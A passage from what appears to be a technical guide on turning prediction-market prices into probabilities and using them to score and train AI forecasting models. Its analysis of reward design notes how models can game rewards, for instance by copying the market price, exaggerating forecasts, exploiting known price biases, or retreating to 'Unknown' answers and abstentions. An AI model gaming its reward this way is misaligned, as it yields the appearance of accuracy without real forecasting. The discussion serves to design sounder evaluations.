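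## Reading a probability from a market price

To compare a forecast with the market, a developer needs the market-implied probability at the time of the forecast, but the exchange supplies only prices. Converting them can take five steps: choose a price from the order book, check that it is current, make the probabilities of exclusive outcomes add up to 1, allow for the wait before the contract pays, and correct any known bias. A mistake in any step can make the model look better or worse than it is.

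### Three prices from one order book

Suppose that the $0.40 contract has the thin order book below, and that its last trade was a purchase at $0.43 two days ago.

| Offers to sell YES | Offers to buy YES |
|---|---|
| 100 at $0.40 | 50 at $0.34 |
| 100 at $0.43 | 150 at $0.26 |

The last trade gives a probability of 0.43 and the midpoint gives 0.37. A depth-weighted price uses the average price of a larger order. Buying 200 contracts costs an average of 41.5 cents each and selling 200 brings in an average of 28 cents each, so the price halfway between gives a probability of about 0.35.

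The last trade is usually the worst choice because its price can be out of date. As Feil and Nendel point out, traders can move the quotes in an order book without trading. Even a recent trade's price depends on whether the buyer or the seller was in a hurry. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, describe a Kalshi contract on whether US consumer prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April 2025. Kalshi displayed 28%, the price of the last trade, while the best bid was 28 cents and the best ask was 32. One purchase at the ask would have raised the displayed figure to 32% without any news about inflation.

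If the true chance in the thin book is 35%, the midpoint is off by 0.02 and the last trade by 0.08. A model that copied the midpoint would then beat a baseline built on the last trade by an average of 0.08² − 0.02² = 0.006 on the Brier score, even with no information of its own about the event. For comparison, GPT-5 beat the market baseline in Prophet Arena by 0.003.

The midpoint works well when the spread is narrow. With a bid of $0.10 and an ask of $0.70, the midpoint is $0.40, even though possibly no trader believes the chance is 40%. Bürgi and colleagues drop contracts whose final spread is above 20 cents. A depth-weighted price is harder to distort with one small order, but it depends on how many contracts it is calculated for. For 50 contracts in the thin book it is $0.37 again, and for 200 it includes bids at $0.26 from people who may only be hoping for a bargain.

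A developer can also exclude markets with old quotes, but this changes which questions remain. For *Forecast-Dojo*, the frozen news archive, Ye and colleagues keep only events with enough trading on most days. They also remove events where the market price already gave the outcome that occurred a probability near 1. Because this second filter depends on the outcome, it makes the market look less accurate. If 98 of 100 contracts priced at $0.98 pay out, removing those 98 leaves only the two that did not. The market still had a better summed Brier score (0.498) than the best model (0.546).

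### Outcomes that don't add up to 1

When exactly one of several outcomes must occur, their probabilities must add up to 1, but the prices of the separate contracts often don't. The usual fix is to divide each price by the total, as Ye and colleagues do, and as Qiu and Qiu (2026) do in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*. The table compares this method with subtracting the same amount from every price.

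| Outcome | Price | Divided by the total (1.10) | Minus 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.545 | 0.575 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.364 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.055 | 0.035 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.036 | 0.015 |

Division takes more than half of the excess from A, which is right if every price is too high by the same percentage. Subtraction is more accurate if each contract is a few cents too expensive, perhaps because of its spread, but it produces negative probabilities for outcomes priced at a cent or two. Using midpoints instead of asks usually reduces the excess, so the choice of method matters less.

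Both methods require a complete list of outcomes. If three listed candidates trade at $0.40, $0.30 and $0.20 because there is a 10% chance that somebody else wins, dividing each price by the total wrongly raises the first candidate's probability from 0.40 to 0.44.

Normalising prices also requires that the outcomes exclude each other. Exchanges list contracts such as "inflation above 0.2%" and "inflation above 0.3%" under one heading, and both can pay. The developer should subtract the second price from the first rather than normalise them. If the first contract costs $0.70 and the second $0.30, the chance of a reported figure of exactly 0.3% is about 40%.

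YES prices that total less than 1 can stay that way because traders who correct them may have to wait for their profit. In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) explain that someone who buys every YES contract for less than a dollar collects the dollar only at settlement. Polymarket lets traders convert a set of NO contracts into cash and YES contracts immediately, but not the reverse. In the paper's order-book data, YES contracts were more often too cheap as a group than too expensive.

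### A dollar paid next year

Suppose that an event has a 99% chance, its contract pays in a year, and traders could earn 4% on their money elsewhere. The contract is worth

0.99 ÷ 1.04 = $0.952

today. A forecaster who says 0.99 will appear to beat the market even though the traders also believe in a 99% chance. Her average advantage is 0.0014 under the Brier score and 0.023 under the log score. The amount is small, but she can collect it on every long-dated question with a near-certain answer.

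Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, call this settlement discounting and write the price as

price = probability × D,

where D is the discount factor, today's value of a certain dollar paid at settlement. Their example is a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, NO traded at about $0.96, so a buyer who waited would earn about 4.2%.

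The estimate of D comes from Polymarket contracts with one side at $0.90 or higher for seven days in a row. It uses the highest prices at each length of time before settlement, on the assumption that these contracts were practically certain and only the delay kept them below a dollar. Dividing other prices by D gives adjusted probabilities.

Before the adjustment, the underpricing of contracts priced at $0.90 or more grew by 1.7 percentage points for every 100 days to settlement. The adjustment removed between 48% and 88% of this trend, depending on how the researchers drew the curve. When they estimated D on some events and applied it to others, the adjustment removed 56% to 93%. But the Brier score hardly changed. For contracts more than 180 days from settlement, it improved from 0.1070 to 0.1063.

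Part of the trend may come from the choice of contracts. Gebele and Matthes excluded markets that later reversed sharply, and a contract with a year to run has more time to reverse than one with a week. The remaining contracts would then look underpriced even without discounting. They also acknowledge that some near-certain contracts are still uncertain, in which case their D is too low and the adjustment raises probabilities too far. They cap adjusted prices that exceed 1 at 1, which makes those prices risky to use as a baseline under the log score.

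The formula also can't hold for both sides of a yes/no contract. If D is 0.96 and YES and NO each cost $0.50, dividing each price by D gives both sides a probability of 0.52, for a total above 1. A YES and a NO together cost a dollar and pay a dollar, so the pair earns no interest, and one side can earn a return only at the other's expense. In the Jesus Christ market, the return on NO came from people who paid 4 cents for YES. A developer can reasonably adjust the probability of the side priced near a dollar and assign the remainder to the other side. It isn't clear that prices near $0.50 need any adjustment.

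The right discount also varies between markets. Kalshi pays interest on collateral, and Gebele and Matthes find that its near-certain contracts trade closer to a dollar than Polymarket's. Polymarket lets traders convert NO contracts, which has a similar effect because it releases cash early. With five mutually exclusive outcomes and a D of 0.96, a near-certain NO should cost about $0.99 instead of $0.96.

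Finally, the developer has to know how long traders expected to wait. Gebele and Matthes use the actual closing date, which is reasonable for studying past prices. In a baseline, the actual date would leak the answer, just as a forecast date counted back from the close does, so the scheduled closing date is the better choice.

### Prices and average beliefs

Economists disagree about what a price measures even when payment is immediate. In 2006, Charles Manski argued that a price can be far from the traders' average belief. In his model, as Bürgi and colleagues summarise it, traders are indifferent to risk and put all their money on whichever contract they think is underpriced.

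At a price of $0.40, each YES buyer pays 40 cents towards a dollar and the matching NO buyer pays 60. If everyone has the same budget, 40% of traders must be buying YES and 60% NO. The YES buyers believe the chance is above 40% and the NO buyers believe it is below, but the price doesn't show by how much. The average belief is lowest if the YES buyers are barely above 0.40 and the NO buyers are all at 0:

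0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.16.

It is highest if the YES buyers are certain and the NO buyers are barely below 0.40:

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64.

In general, a price of p is compatible with any average belief between p² and 2p − p².

Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that traders don't usually stake everything they have. They assumed that traders maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, which leads to Kelly bets. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) explains that the price then equals the average belief weighted by each trader's budget. If a trader with $900 puts the chance at 30% and one with $100 puts it at 80%, the price is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.35, while the unweighted average is 0.55. The two averages agree only if richer traders are no more optimistic or pessimistic than poorer ones. Bürgi and colleagues add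 that, according to later work by He and Treich, the result doesn't carry over to other risk preferences in the same standard family.

Trade prices can mislead even when every informed trader agrees. In *The Informational Content of the Limit Order Book*, Groeger (2016) imagines informed traders who all expect an event to happen, while uninformed traders keep selling YES for 25 cents or less, so every trade price makes the event look unlikely. The example assumes that the informed traders don't bid against one another, since competition would raise the price. But even with every order from PredictIt's market on the 2016 Iowa Republican caucus, Groeger could not show whether traders, on average, thought the outcome more likely than not, because the estimated range for their average belief included 50%.

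A market price can serve as a baseline as long as it is well calibrated, even if it differs from the traders' average belief. A developer can check the calibration against past outcomes.

### The favourite–longshot bias

In many betting markets, unlikely outcomes (longshots) cost too much and likely ones (favourites) too little. Bürgi and colleagues found this favourite–longshot bias on Kalshi, using 46,282 contracts from 2021 to April 2025. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit on average. For YES contracts, the fitted relationship, in percentage points and cents, is

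win rate − price = −1.74 + 0.034 × price.

By this formula, 5-cent contracts pay out 3.4% of the time, 40-cent contracts 39.6% and 95-cent contracts 96.5%. The errors in probability are therefore much smaller than the percentage losses, because an error of one or two points is a large share of a 5-cent price. The formula gives 1-cent contracts a negative probability, so a developer can't use it for the cheapest contracts.

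Discounting can't explain much of this bias. All the prices come from the last ten days before closing, and ten days' interest at 4% a year is about a tenth of a cent per dollar. The bid-ask spread may contribute. The data are trade prices, and impatient buyers, who pay the ask, bought more than half of the cheapest contracts, so a baseline built on midpoints might need a smaller correction. The bias also varied over time, with a slope of 0.048 in 2024 and 0.021 in early 2025.

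Fees can also make prices differ from probabilities. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* describes a simple model in which the price equals the true probability when there are no fees. A fee on winnings generally breaks that equality, but a trading fee charged equally on both sides of the contract preserves it.

On Polymarket, the size and even the direction of the bias depend on how researchers average the data. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined 588 million trades. These are their results for purchases below 10 cents:

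| Averaging method | Return | Win rate minus price |
|---|---|---|
| All purchases pooled | −19.3% | −0.23 points |
| Each contract market counts equally | −6.3% | +0.24 points |
| Each event counts equally | +4.1% | +0.20 points |

An event such as an election can contain dozens of contract markets, and longshots did worse in events with many markets. The pooled loss is uncertain, with an interval from −47% to +8%. The bias was clear in politics and crypto but absent in sport. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which compares Kalshi and Polymarket, likewise warns that combining subjects can hide large differences between them.

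An average error of a quarter of a percentage point raises a baseline's Brier score by less than 0.00001. But particular markets may still have larger errors, and these don't always follow the usual pattern. In a small study of Polymarket contracts on daily maximum temperatures, Qiu and Qiu found that favourites were overpriced. Contracts priced between $0.75 and $0.95 six hours before the day's peak temperature paid out about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. A developer who applied the Kalshi formula to these contracts would raise the probabilities when they should be lowered.

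### Fitting the correction on earlier questions

If the baseline has a known bias, the model can earn a reward without researching any event. It can copy the market price but forecast 3.4% whenever the price is 5 cents, which slightly beats the baseline. The developer can remove this reward by correcting the baseline in the same way, but has to estimate the correction from questions outside the evaluation.

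Suppose the evaluation includes 20 contracts priced at $0.05, each with a true chance of 5%, and three happen to pay out. A correction fitted to these outcomes would change the baseline from 0.05 to 0.15 and improve its Brier score from 0.1375 to 0.1275. A model that correctly said 0.05 would then appear less accurate than the market, because the baseline was fitted to the outcomes it is scored on. A developer can also make the model look too good by trying several corrections and keeping the one that gives it the largest lead, since this selects a weak baseline.

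Qiu and Qiu avoided this by fitting a flexible curve to prices from December to May and testing it on July's events. The average log loss (the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better) fell from 1.4450 to 1.4445, and none of the improvements they measured was statistically significant. A bias visible in past data may therefore help little in correcting later prices.

Corrections can also overlap. A 95-cent contract that pays in a year becomes 0.988 after a discount adjustment at 4%, and applying the Kalshi formula then raises it above 1. The formula comes from contracts within ten days of closing, so a contract a year from payout is far outside its data. Developers need to test each combination of corrections on later questions and report the uncorrected midpoint as well, so that readers can see how much of the model's lead depends on the adjustments.

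## Scoring a forecast against the market

A Brier score of 0.20 is good on questions where the market scored 0.24 and poor on questions where it scored 0.13. A developer who has the market-implied probability from the moment of the forecast can instead use the score gap, which is the difference between the model's score and the market's. The score gap is clearly better than the raw score for comparing models, but as a training reward it often has the same effect.

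### Brier and log versions of the score gap

Let p be the forecast, m the market-implied probability and y the outcome, 1 or 0. The Brier version of the score gap is

(m − y)² − (p − y)².

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* reports the average of this number as "Alpha", taking m from the market at the deadline for forecasts. The log version, which Ye and colleagues call Information-α in *Forecast-Dojo*, is

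ln(forecaster's probability for the actual outcome) − ln(market's probability for it).

Suppose a forecaster says 0.55 for the $0.40 contract.

| Version | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | +0.158 | −0.143 |
| Log | +0.318 | −0.288 |

A forecaster who repeats the market price scores zero under both versions, whatever the outcome, because p equals m. Under the plain reward of 1 − (p − y)², the same forecast would score 0.76 on average if the price equals the true probability.

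If q is the true probability, the Brier version averages

(m − q)² − (p − q)².

The event's uncertainty affects both scores equally, so it cancels in the difference between them. If the $0.40 price is right, the forecast of 0.55 scores worse than the market by 0.15², or 0.0225, on average.

The log version is also, up to a scale factor, what a trader earns in Hanson's automated market. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on automated markets for combined bets, shows that the operator loses b × ln(new price ÷ old price) on the outcome that occurs, where b sets how much money it takes to move the price. With b at $100, a trader who moves the price from 0.40 to 0.55 makes about $32 if the event happens. Neither version includes divergence, unlike the order-book profits that Gu and colleagues break down, so a forecaster can't raise the score gap just by disagreeing more strongly with the market.

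### The market's score cancels within a group

A developer might expect a reward based on the score gap to push a model beyond the market price. In GRPO, it makes no difference. All rollouts in a group answer the same question, so they share one price and one outcome, and the developer subtracts the same number from every reward. The group's average falls by that number too. Writing S for a rollout's score and M for the market's score,

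(S − M) − (average S − M) = S − average S.

Subtracting a constant from the rewards doesn't change their standard deviation, so the result holds both for the standard version of GRPO that Levy describes, which divides by the standard deviation, and for the version without the division that Ye and colleagues use to train AlphaBet.

In the next table, four rollouts forecast the event behind the $0.40 contract, and the event happens. The advantages are without the division.

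| Forecast | Brier reward | Advantage | Score gap | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.64 | −0.305 | −0.28 | −0.305 |
| 0.40 (copies the price) | −0.36 | −0.025 | 0 | −0.025 |
| 0.50 | −0.25 | +0.085 | +0.11 | +0.085 |
| 0.70 | −0.09 | +0.245 | +0.27 | +0.245 |

The copied forecast has a score gap of zero, but its advantage is nonzero because training compares it with the other rollouts. Here it scored slightly below the group's average. If the event had not happened, its advantage would have been +0.075. If the market price equals the event's true probability, the copied forecast has an average advantage of +0.035 in this group, so training makes copying more likely even though the market's score is subtracted.

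Subtracting the market's score can still help an algorithm that makes only one rollout per question and so has no group average to subtract. Suppose an event priced at $0.05 happens. A forecast of 0.06 gets a Brier reward of −0.88, but it beats the market's score by 0.02. The market's score doesn't depend on the model's answer, so subtracting it leaves the average training update unchanged while removing much of the variation due to luck. Subtracting a group average has nearly the same effect. Ye and colleagues prove that it keeps the direction of the expected update and multiplies its size by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of rollouts. Afifi and colleagues use eight rollouts per question, which makes that factor seven-eighths.

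The cancellation works only with plain subtraction. Suppose the developer rewards the model for beating the market but replaces every negative score gap with zero. On a fairly priced $0.40 contract, a forecast of 1.00 then receives 0.36 if the event happens and zero otherwise, for an average of 0.144. The honest forecast of 0.40 always receives zero. This reward would teach the model to make extreme forecasts.

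### When the subtraction matters

The market's score no longer cancels out when the developer compares rewards from different questions. One simple training method is to collect rollouts on many questions and fine-tune the model to imitate those with the best scores. Suppose one rollout forecasts 0.95 for an event priced at $0.97, another forecasts 0.60 for an event priced at $0.50, and both events happen. The first rollout has the better Brier score (0.0025 against 0.16), although it was less accurate than the market. The second has the better score gap, which is the market's Brier score minus the rollout's (+0.09 against −0.0016). Selecting by raw score would fill the training data with easy questions.

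The same problem arises when interpreting test results. Afifi and colleagues, who hid market prices from their models, report results for all 265 test questions and for the 104 with a price between $0.30 and $0.70. Readers can calculate the results for the other 161 from these two sets.

| Market price | Market's Brier score | Trained model's Brier score | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 to $0.70 | 0.232 | 0.274 | −0.042 |
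| $0.10 to $0.30 or $0.70 to $0.90 | 0.161 | 0.241 | −0.080 |
| All questions | 0.189 | 0.254 | −0.065 |

The model's raw score was worse on the uncertain questions, but it trailed the market by only about half as much there. The raw scores don't show that it trailed most on questions where traders already had a fairly strong opinion.

Optional answering also prevents the cancellation, because a rollout that gives no answer has no forecast to compare with the market. If the developer rewards an answer with the score gap and gives zero for abstaining, then abstaining earns the same as copying the price. A flat reward for abstaining can discourage forecasts that improve on the price, and the score gap avoids this. Suppose the model correctly believes that the event behind the $0.40 contract has a 50% chance. An honest answer earns an average of 0.75 under the plain Brier reward, so a flat reward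 of 0.80 would make abstaining the better choice. Under the score gap, the same answer earns an average of +0.01, so answering is better. In general, the model should answer whenever its forecast is closer to the truth than the price is.

Under this rule, however, a model that usually does worse than the market is better off abstaining on almost every question. Afifi and colleagues' trained model would lose an average of 0.065 by answering, so reinforcement learning would probably lead it to stop answering. Their flat reward of 0.55 for abstaining avoids this problem.

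Training can lead a model to such safe options. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model answered open-ended questions and stated its confidence in each answer. When trained on the Brier score alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. The researchers attribute this to the small reward for a correct guess made with low confidence. Adding a reward for correct answers cut the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4%.

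In a third case, the model chooses when to answer, so different rollouts face different prices and the market's score is no longer constant. A raw Brier reward lets the model gain by waiting for more evidence, while the score gap compares it with a market forecast that also improves over time. In *Forecast-Dojo*, the models' average summed Brier score improved by 0.064 between the first and last thirds of an event's life, while the market's improved by 0.159, from 0.597 to 0.438. Waiting would therefore have improved these models' raw scores but widened their deficit to the market from 0.073 to 0.168. The score gap removes the reward for waiting until the answer is obvious, but it does not stop a model from answering just after a piece of news, before the price has moved.

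### Showing or hiding the price

The developer also has to decide whether to show the model the market price before it answers. If the model sees the price, the score gap measures what the model adds to the market. Otherwise, the gap compares the model's own research with everything the traders knew.

Afifi and colleagues tested models with and without access to the market price. When the models could look up the price, their Brier scores were all between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's 0.189, and none reliably beat it. Hiding the price worsened the frontier models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075 and those of the two 35-billion-parameter models, one trained and one untrained, by about 0.04. The researchers point out that these differences are several times larger than any effect of training they measured, and that a developer could reverse a ranking by choosing which model sees the price.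 With prices hidden, their trained model led Claude Opus 4.5 by only 0.002.

A program that repeated the market price would have scored 0.189, so the models near 0.215 made their forecasts worse by departing from it. Some may not have looked at the price. In one recorded rollout on a question about a meeting between Trump and Iran, the trained model found an April 2026 article about the negotiations and answered 0.20 without calling the price tools. The market was at 0.11, and no meeting took place. Failing to check the price may partly explain why the smaller models appeared to benefit less from it.

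Afifi and colleagues hide the price during training because they want the model to earn its reward through research. The cancellation result supports that choice. If the price is visible and every rollout repeats it, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Changing the reward to the score gap wouldn't help, since the rewards would still be equal. The developer has to hide the price or make the rollouts differ some other way.

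Levy's reward treats the market price as the right answer. Levy trained small models on Polymarket's 512 most heavily traded yes/no questions and reports that one with 1.5 billion parameters outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Levy measured performance by closeness to the market's probabilities, so the result shows better agreement with traders but doesn't show better forecasts of events. Xu et al. describe the choice between outcomes and prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias, because prices provide a steadier signal but may contain errors from thin trading or from traders following one another.

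Hiding the price has a cost when the developer interprets the result, because a model can trail the market and still know something useful. Suppose the market's squared distance from the true probability averages 0.01, the model's averages 0.04, and their errors are unrelated. The model's score gap is −0.03. But a forecast that gives the price a weight of 80% and the model a weight of 20% has an average squared distance of

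0.8² × 0.01 + 0.2² × 0.04 = 0.008,

which is a score gap of +0.002. A developer can check for this after hiding the price by combining the two forecasts, provided that she chooses the weights using earlier questions. In Afifi and colleagues' test with visible prices, the models had the chance to make this combination themselves and didn't reliably gain from it.

### Twelve models against the market

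*Forecast-Dojo* uses market prices only for scoring and keeps them out of the models' prompts. The best of its 12 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a summed Brier score of 0.546, worse than the market's 0.498. Information-α was negative for every model, with or without research tools. The table gives results for six of the models using a news archive and a notebook that they carried from one forecast date to the next. The last column converts Information-α into a ratio, where 90% means that the model gave the actual outcome, on a geometric average, 90% of the probability that the market gave it.

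| Forecaster | Summed Brier score | Brier score gap | Information-α | Probability relative to market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.498 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.546 | −0.048 | −0.104 | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.571 | −0.073 | −0.198 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.605 | −0.107 | −0.300 | 74% |
| GLM-5 | 0.632 | −0.134 | −0.398 | 67% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.688 | −0.190 | −0.720 | 49% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.696 | −0.198 | −0.584 | 56% |

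The two versions of the score gap rank the last two models in opposite order. Nemotron has the better Brier score but the worse Information-α, probably because it more often gave the actual outcome almost no probability. The log score penalizes that heavily, even though *Forecast-Dojo* counts any probability below 0.001 as 0.001.

Ye and colleagues caution that market prices may reflect information outside the news archive, so they treat the market as an external reference rather than a forecaster with the same evidence. The table therefore can't show how much of the models' shortfall came from poor judgement.

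The dataset also gives the models an advantage over the market. The market-implied probability is an average over the whole day, while the models can read any article dated that day. If an announcement at noon moves a price from $0.30 to $0.70, the average is about $0.50, and a model that reads the announcement and answers 0.70 appears to be ahead of the traders. Such days are more common than in a random sample, because the rule for choosing forecast dates favours large price movements and, to a lesser extent, heavy news coverage. Since this advantage favours the models, it can't explain why they lost.

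The way the researchers excluded inactive events probably also improves the market's score. They counted trades in the contract for the outcome that eventually occurred, so an event could be excluded because traders had ignored that outcome. This would remove one of the market's worst forecasts.

Training can narrow a model's gap with the market even when the reward doesn't include the market price. Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet with the plain Brier score, and its Information-α on the same events rose from −0.726 to −0.399. Before training, it scored about the same as a forecaster that gave every outcome equal probability (−0.727). Training raised the probability it gave the actual outcome from about 48% to 67% of the market's.

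The market also led in a smaller test on live questions. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, the market had a Brier score of 0.134 on 126 Polymarket questions from one week, and every agent had a negative Alpha. The best agent scored 0.147. With so few questions, chance could easily explain that gap, but it is a less plausible explanation for GPT-5.5's deficit of 0.071.

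The same kind of result can look like success against a weaker reference. Li and colleagues compared models with the overall share of YES outcomes, and all four Claude models beat it by 0.024 to 0.033 on newer questions. They acknowledge that without market prices or expert forecasts, they can't tell how far the models were from what was achievable.

### What the score gap still rewards and penalises

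A forecaster can lose to the market without making a mistake. Suppose traders have seen a private poll that puts a candidate's chance at 60%, while the public evidence supports only 45%. If a model reads the public evidence perfectly and answers 0.45, its squared error will be higher than that of a $0.60 market price by an average of 0.15², or 0.0225. In the AlphaBet paper, Ye and colleagues divide a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, from evidence it didn't obtain, and a reporting gap, from misjudging the evidence it has. By this division, the model's whole shortfall here is an information gap.

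Within a GRPO group, this penalty cancels along with the rest of the market's score, so it doesn't distort training. But a model will look worse on subjects where traders have good private sources, which makes comparisons between subjects misleading. If abstaining scores zero, the model will also learn to abstain on those questions. Showing the model the market price largely removes the penalty, because the model can then use the information reflected in the traders' bids.

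Hiding the price isn't always effective, because news articles quote market odds. Afifi and colleagues' filters are meant to remove market sites and leaks, but an article from the day before the cutoff that reports a 40% chance on Polymarket is neither. *Forecast-Dojo*'s news archive may well contain many such articles. How often models use them is unknown, but the effect could be substantial. If a frontier model found up-to-date odds for one question in five, and they helped as much as the price tools did in Afifi and colleagues' test, its average Brier score would improve by 0.011 to 0.015. A developer could delete sentences that quote market odds, but would also have to decide whether to delete bookmakers' odds and forecasts from polling models.

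When the price is visible, a model can also earn a positive score gap by correcting a known bias, such as overpriced longshots. Answering 0.034, the fitted formula's estimate, for Kalshi's 5-cent contracts would gain 0.016², or about 0.00026, per question on average. The cancellation does not remove this gain, because the corrected forecast has a better average Brier score than a copied price in the same group.

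Weak prices in thin markets offer much larger gains. The contract in the earlier example had a bid of $0.10, an ask of $0.70 and a midpoint of $0.40. If such events happen 20% of the time, a model that knows only this base rate gains an average of 0.04 over the midpoint, about 150 times as much as from the longshot correction. Activity filters help, but they can be loose. For events with several outcomes, *Forecast-Dojo* counts a day as active if the relevant contract had at least five trades and 50 shares changed hands, which is at most $50 worth of contracts. Developers can report the score gap separately for thin and heavily traded markets to see whether a model's lead depends on prices that few people had tried to correct.

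## Paper trading at frozen prices

The score gap compares two probabilities and involves no trade. A developer may still want a result in dollars, because it takes account of the prices at which someone could actually have bought. Paper trading against a price snapshot, a record of the market at one moment, gives such a result without real orders. For the $0.40 contract, the procedure could be:

1. At noon, a program records the best bid ($0.34), the best ask ($0.40) and, where available, the number of contracts on offer at each price.
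2. The model gets information from before noon and states a probability.
3. A fixed rule turns that probability into a bet. The simplest rule buys one YES contract if the forecast is above the ask, one NO contract if it is below the bid, and nothing in between.
4. The program fills the bet at the recorded price, which is $0.40 for YES or $0.66 for NO.
5. The bet stays open until settlement. A YES contract then gains 60 cents or loses 40.

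Freezing the price removes several kinds of trading skill from the result. The model's bets can't move the market, so it gains nothing by splitting a large order into small ones. A rollout that spends ten minutes on research gets the same $0.40 price as one that answers in ten seconds, so acting faster doesn't get it a better offer. The model also can't buy at $0.40 and resell at $0.45 the next day, because it has to hold every contract to settlement.

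What the model learns then depends mostly on the betting rule.

### What three betting rules reward

Suppose the model believes the event has a 50% chance. If we ignore the spread for now, YES costs $0.40 and NO costs $0.60. The table shows the reward the model can expect, given its belief, for each of five reports. In the formulas, p is the report and q is the price.

| Report | One contract | 2(p − q) contracts | 2(p − q) contracts, minus (p − q)² |
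|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| 0.45 | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.0075 |
| 0.50 (honest) | +0.10 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.04 | 0 |
| 1.00 | +0.10 | +0.12 | −0.24 |

A one-contract bet rewards the model only for being on the correct side of the price. If a contract costs $0.40 and the true probability is 0.50, every forecast above 0.40 leads to the same purchase and earns the same 10 cents on average, so the reward doesn't favor a forecast of 0.50 over 1.00. When all the rollouts in a GRPO group give forecasts above 0.40, they also get the same reward as each other, and the question provides no training signal.

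If the number of contracts grows with the gap between forecast and price, the reward depends on the size of the forecast, but an honest forecast doesn't maximize it. An honest report earns 2 cents on average and a report of 1.00 earns 12 cents, so a model trained on this reward would learn to exaggerate every disagreement with the market.

Subtracting (p − q)² makes honest reporting the best strategy again. The honest report now earns 0.01, and the report of 1.00 loses 0.24. By the profit identity, (p − q)² is the divergence, so the reward from the simulated trade is now just the Brier score gap.

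With a real spread, a forecast between the bid and the ask leads to no bet and earns zero. An honest forecast still has at least as high an expected reward as any other, but if the bid is 0.34 and the ask is 0.40, a model whose estimate is 0.37 earns the same for any answer in that range. Trading fees widen the range. The market's score also no longer cancels out completely within a GRPO group, because different rollouts may be compared with different prices.

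Dividing profit by the money staked also distorts the reward. Gu and colleagues built four synthetic forecasters that had the same Brier score on 27,516 markets but departed from the market price in different patterns. When their shared score was worse than the market's, the forecaster that stayed closest to the price lost 77 cents per dollar staked on the matching bets, while the other three lost between 30 and 60 cents. When the shared score was better than the market's, the closest forecaster made 49 cents per dollar and the others made 38 to 45. A forecaster who stays close to the price stakes little money, so the same score gap is larger relative to the stake. A model rewarded for its return per dollar could therefore gain by changing how far its forecasts are from the price, without becoming more accurate.

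### Log wealth and the log score

A developer can also reward honest forecasts without subtracting anything from the profit. The developer gives the model a paper dollar for each question, divides it among the outcomes in proportion to the forecast, and rewards the logarithm of the dollar's final value. This is a Kelly bet, named after J. L. Kelly, who published the rule in 1956.

If outcome y occurs, the reward is

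ln(p_y/q_y) = ln p_y − ln q_y,

which is the forecaster's log score minus the market's. The next table applies this to the $0.40 contract, again with a true belief of 0.50 and no spread.

| Report | Wealth if the event happens | Wealth if it doesn't | Average wealth | Average log wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | 0 |
| 0.50 (honest) | $1.25 | $0.83 | $1.04 | +0.020 |
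| 0.60 | $1.50 | $0.67 | $1.08 | 0 |
| 0.80 | $2.00 | $0.33 | $1.17 | −0.203 |
| 1.00 | $2.50 | $0 | $1.25 | minus infinity |

The logarithm is essential. If the developer rewards average wealth in dollars, reporting certainty earns 25 cents and reporting honestly earns 4, even though the bets are the same. With log wealth, the honest report gives the highest average, and overstating the chance by ten percentage points cancels the whole gain.

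A forecaster who bets on both sides of a yes/no question is partly betting against herself. In the table's second row, she spends 50 cents on YES and 50 on NO. The Kelly formula for two outcomes, (p − q)/(1 − q), instead puts one-sixth of the dollar on YES and keeps the rest as cash, which leaves her with the same $1.25 if YES wins or $0.83 if NO wins. The two methods give different results once there is a spread. At asks of $0.40 and $0.66, an honest forecaster's average log wealth is −0.027 if she splits the whole dollar, but still +0.020 if she keeps the unused part as cash. Under the full split, reporting her true probability still maximizes her expected log wealth, because the asks don't depend on her report, but her result no longer indicates whether she had a worthwhile bet. If the asks on all outcomes total less than a dollar, part of the reward is riskless profit.

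A developer has to use the full Kelly stake for this to work. Many traders bet only a fraction of it, and Raven, the trading system that Wang and colleagues tested, stakes a quarter because its probabilities are only estimates. That is sensible for protecting a bankroll. But staking a quarter has the same effect as replacing the forecast with a mixture of one part forecast and three parts market price:

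¼p + ¾q.

A model rewarded for log wealth would learn to choose p so that the mixture equals its true belief. With a belief of 0.50 and a price of $0.40, it would have to report 0.80, exaggerating its difference from the price fourfold to offset the caution built into the stake.

This reward also penalizes a wrong forecast of 0 or 1 without limit, as the log score does. Within a GRPO group, it trains the model exactly as the plain log score would.

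### Turtel and colleagues' one-share bets

Turtel and colleagues used the one-contract rule to test their trained model rather than to reward it. Each bet used the last price quoted on Polymarket, plus the extra cent for costs. In the paper's December 2025 version, betting on 1,265 questions made $52 with their model's forecasts and $39 with those of OpenAI's o1.

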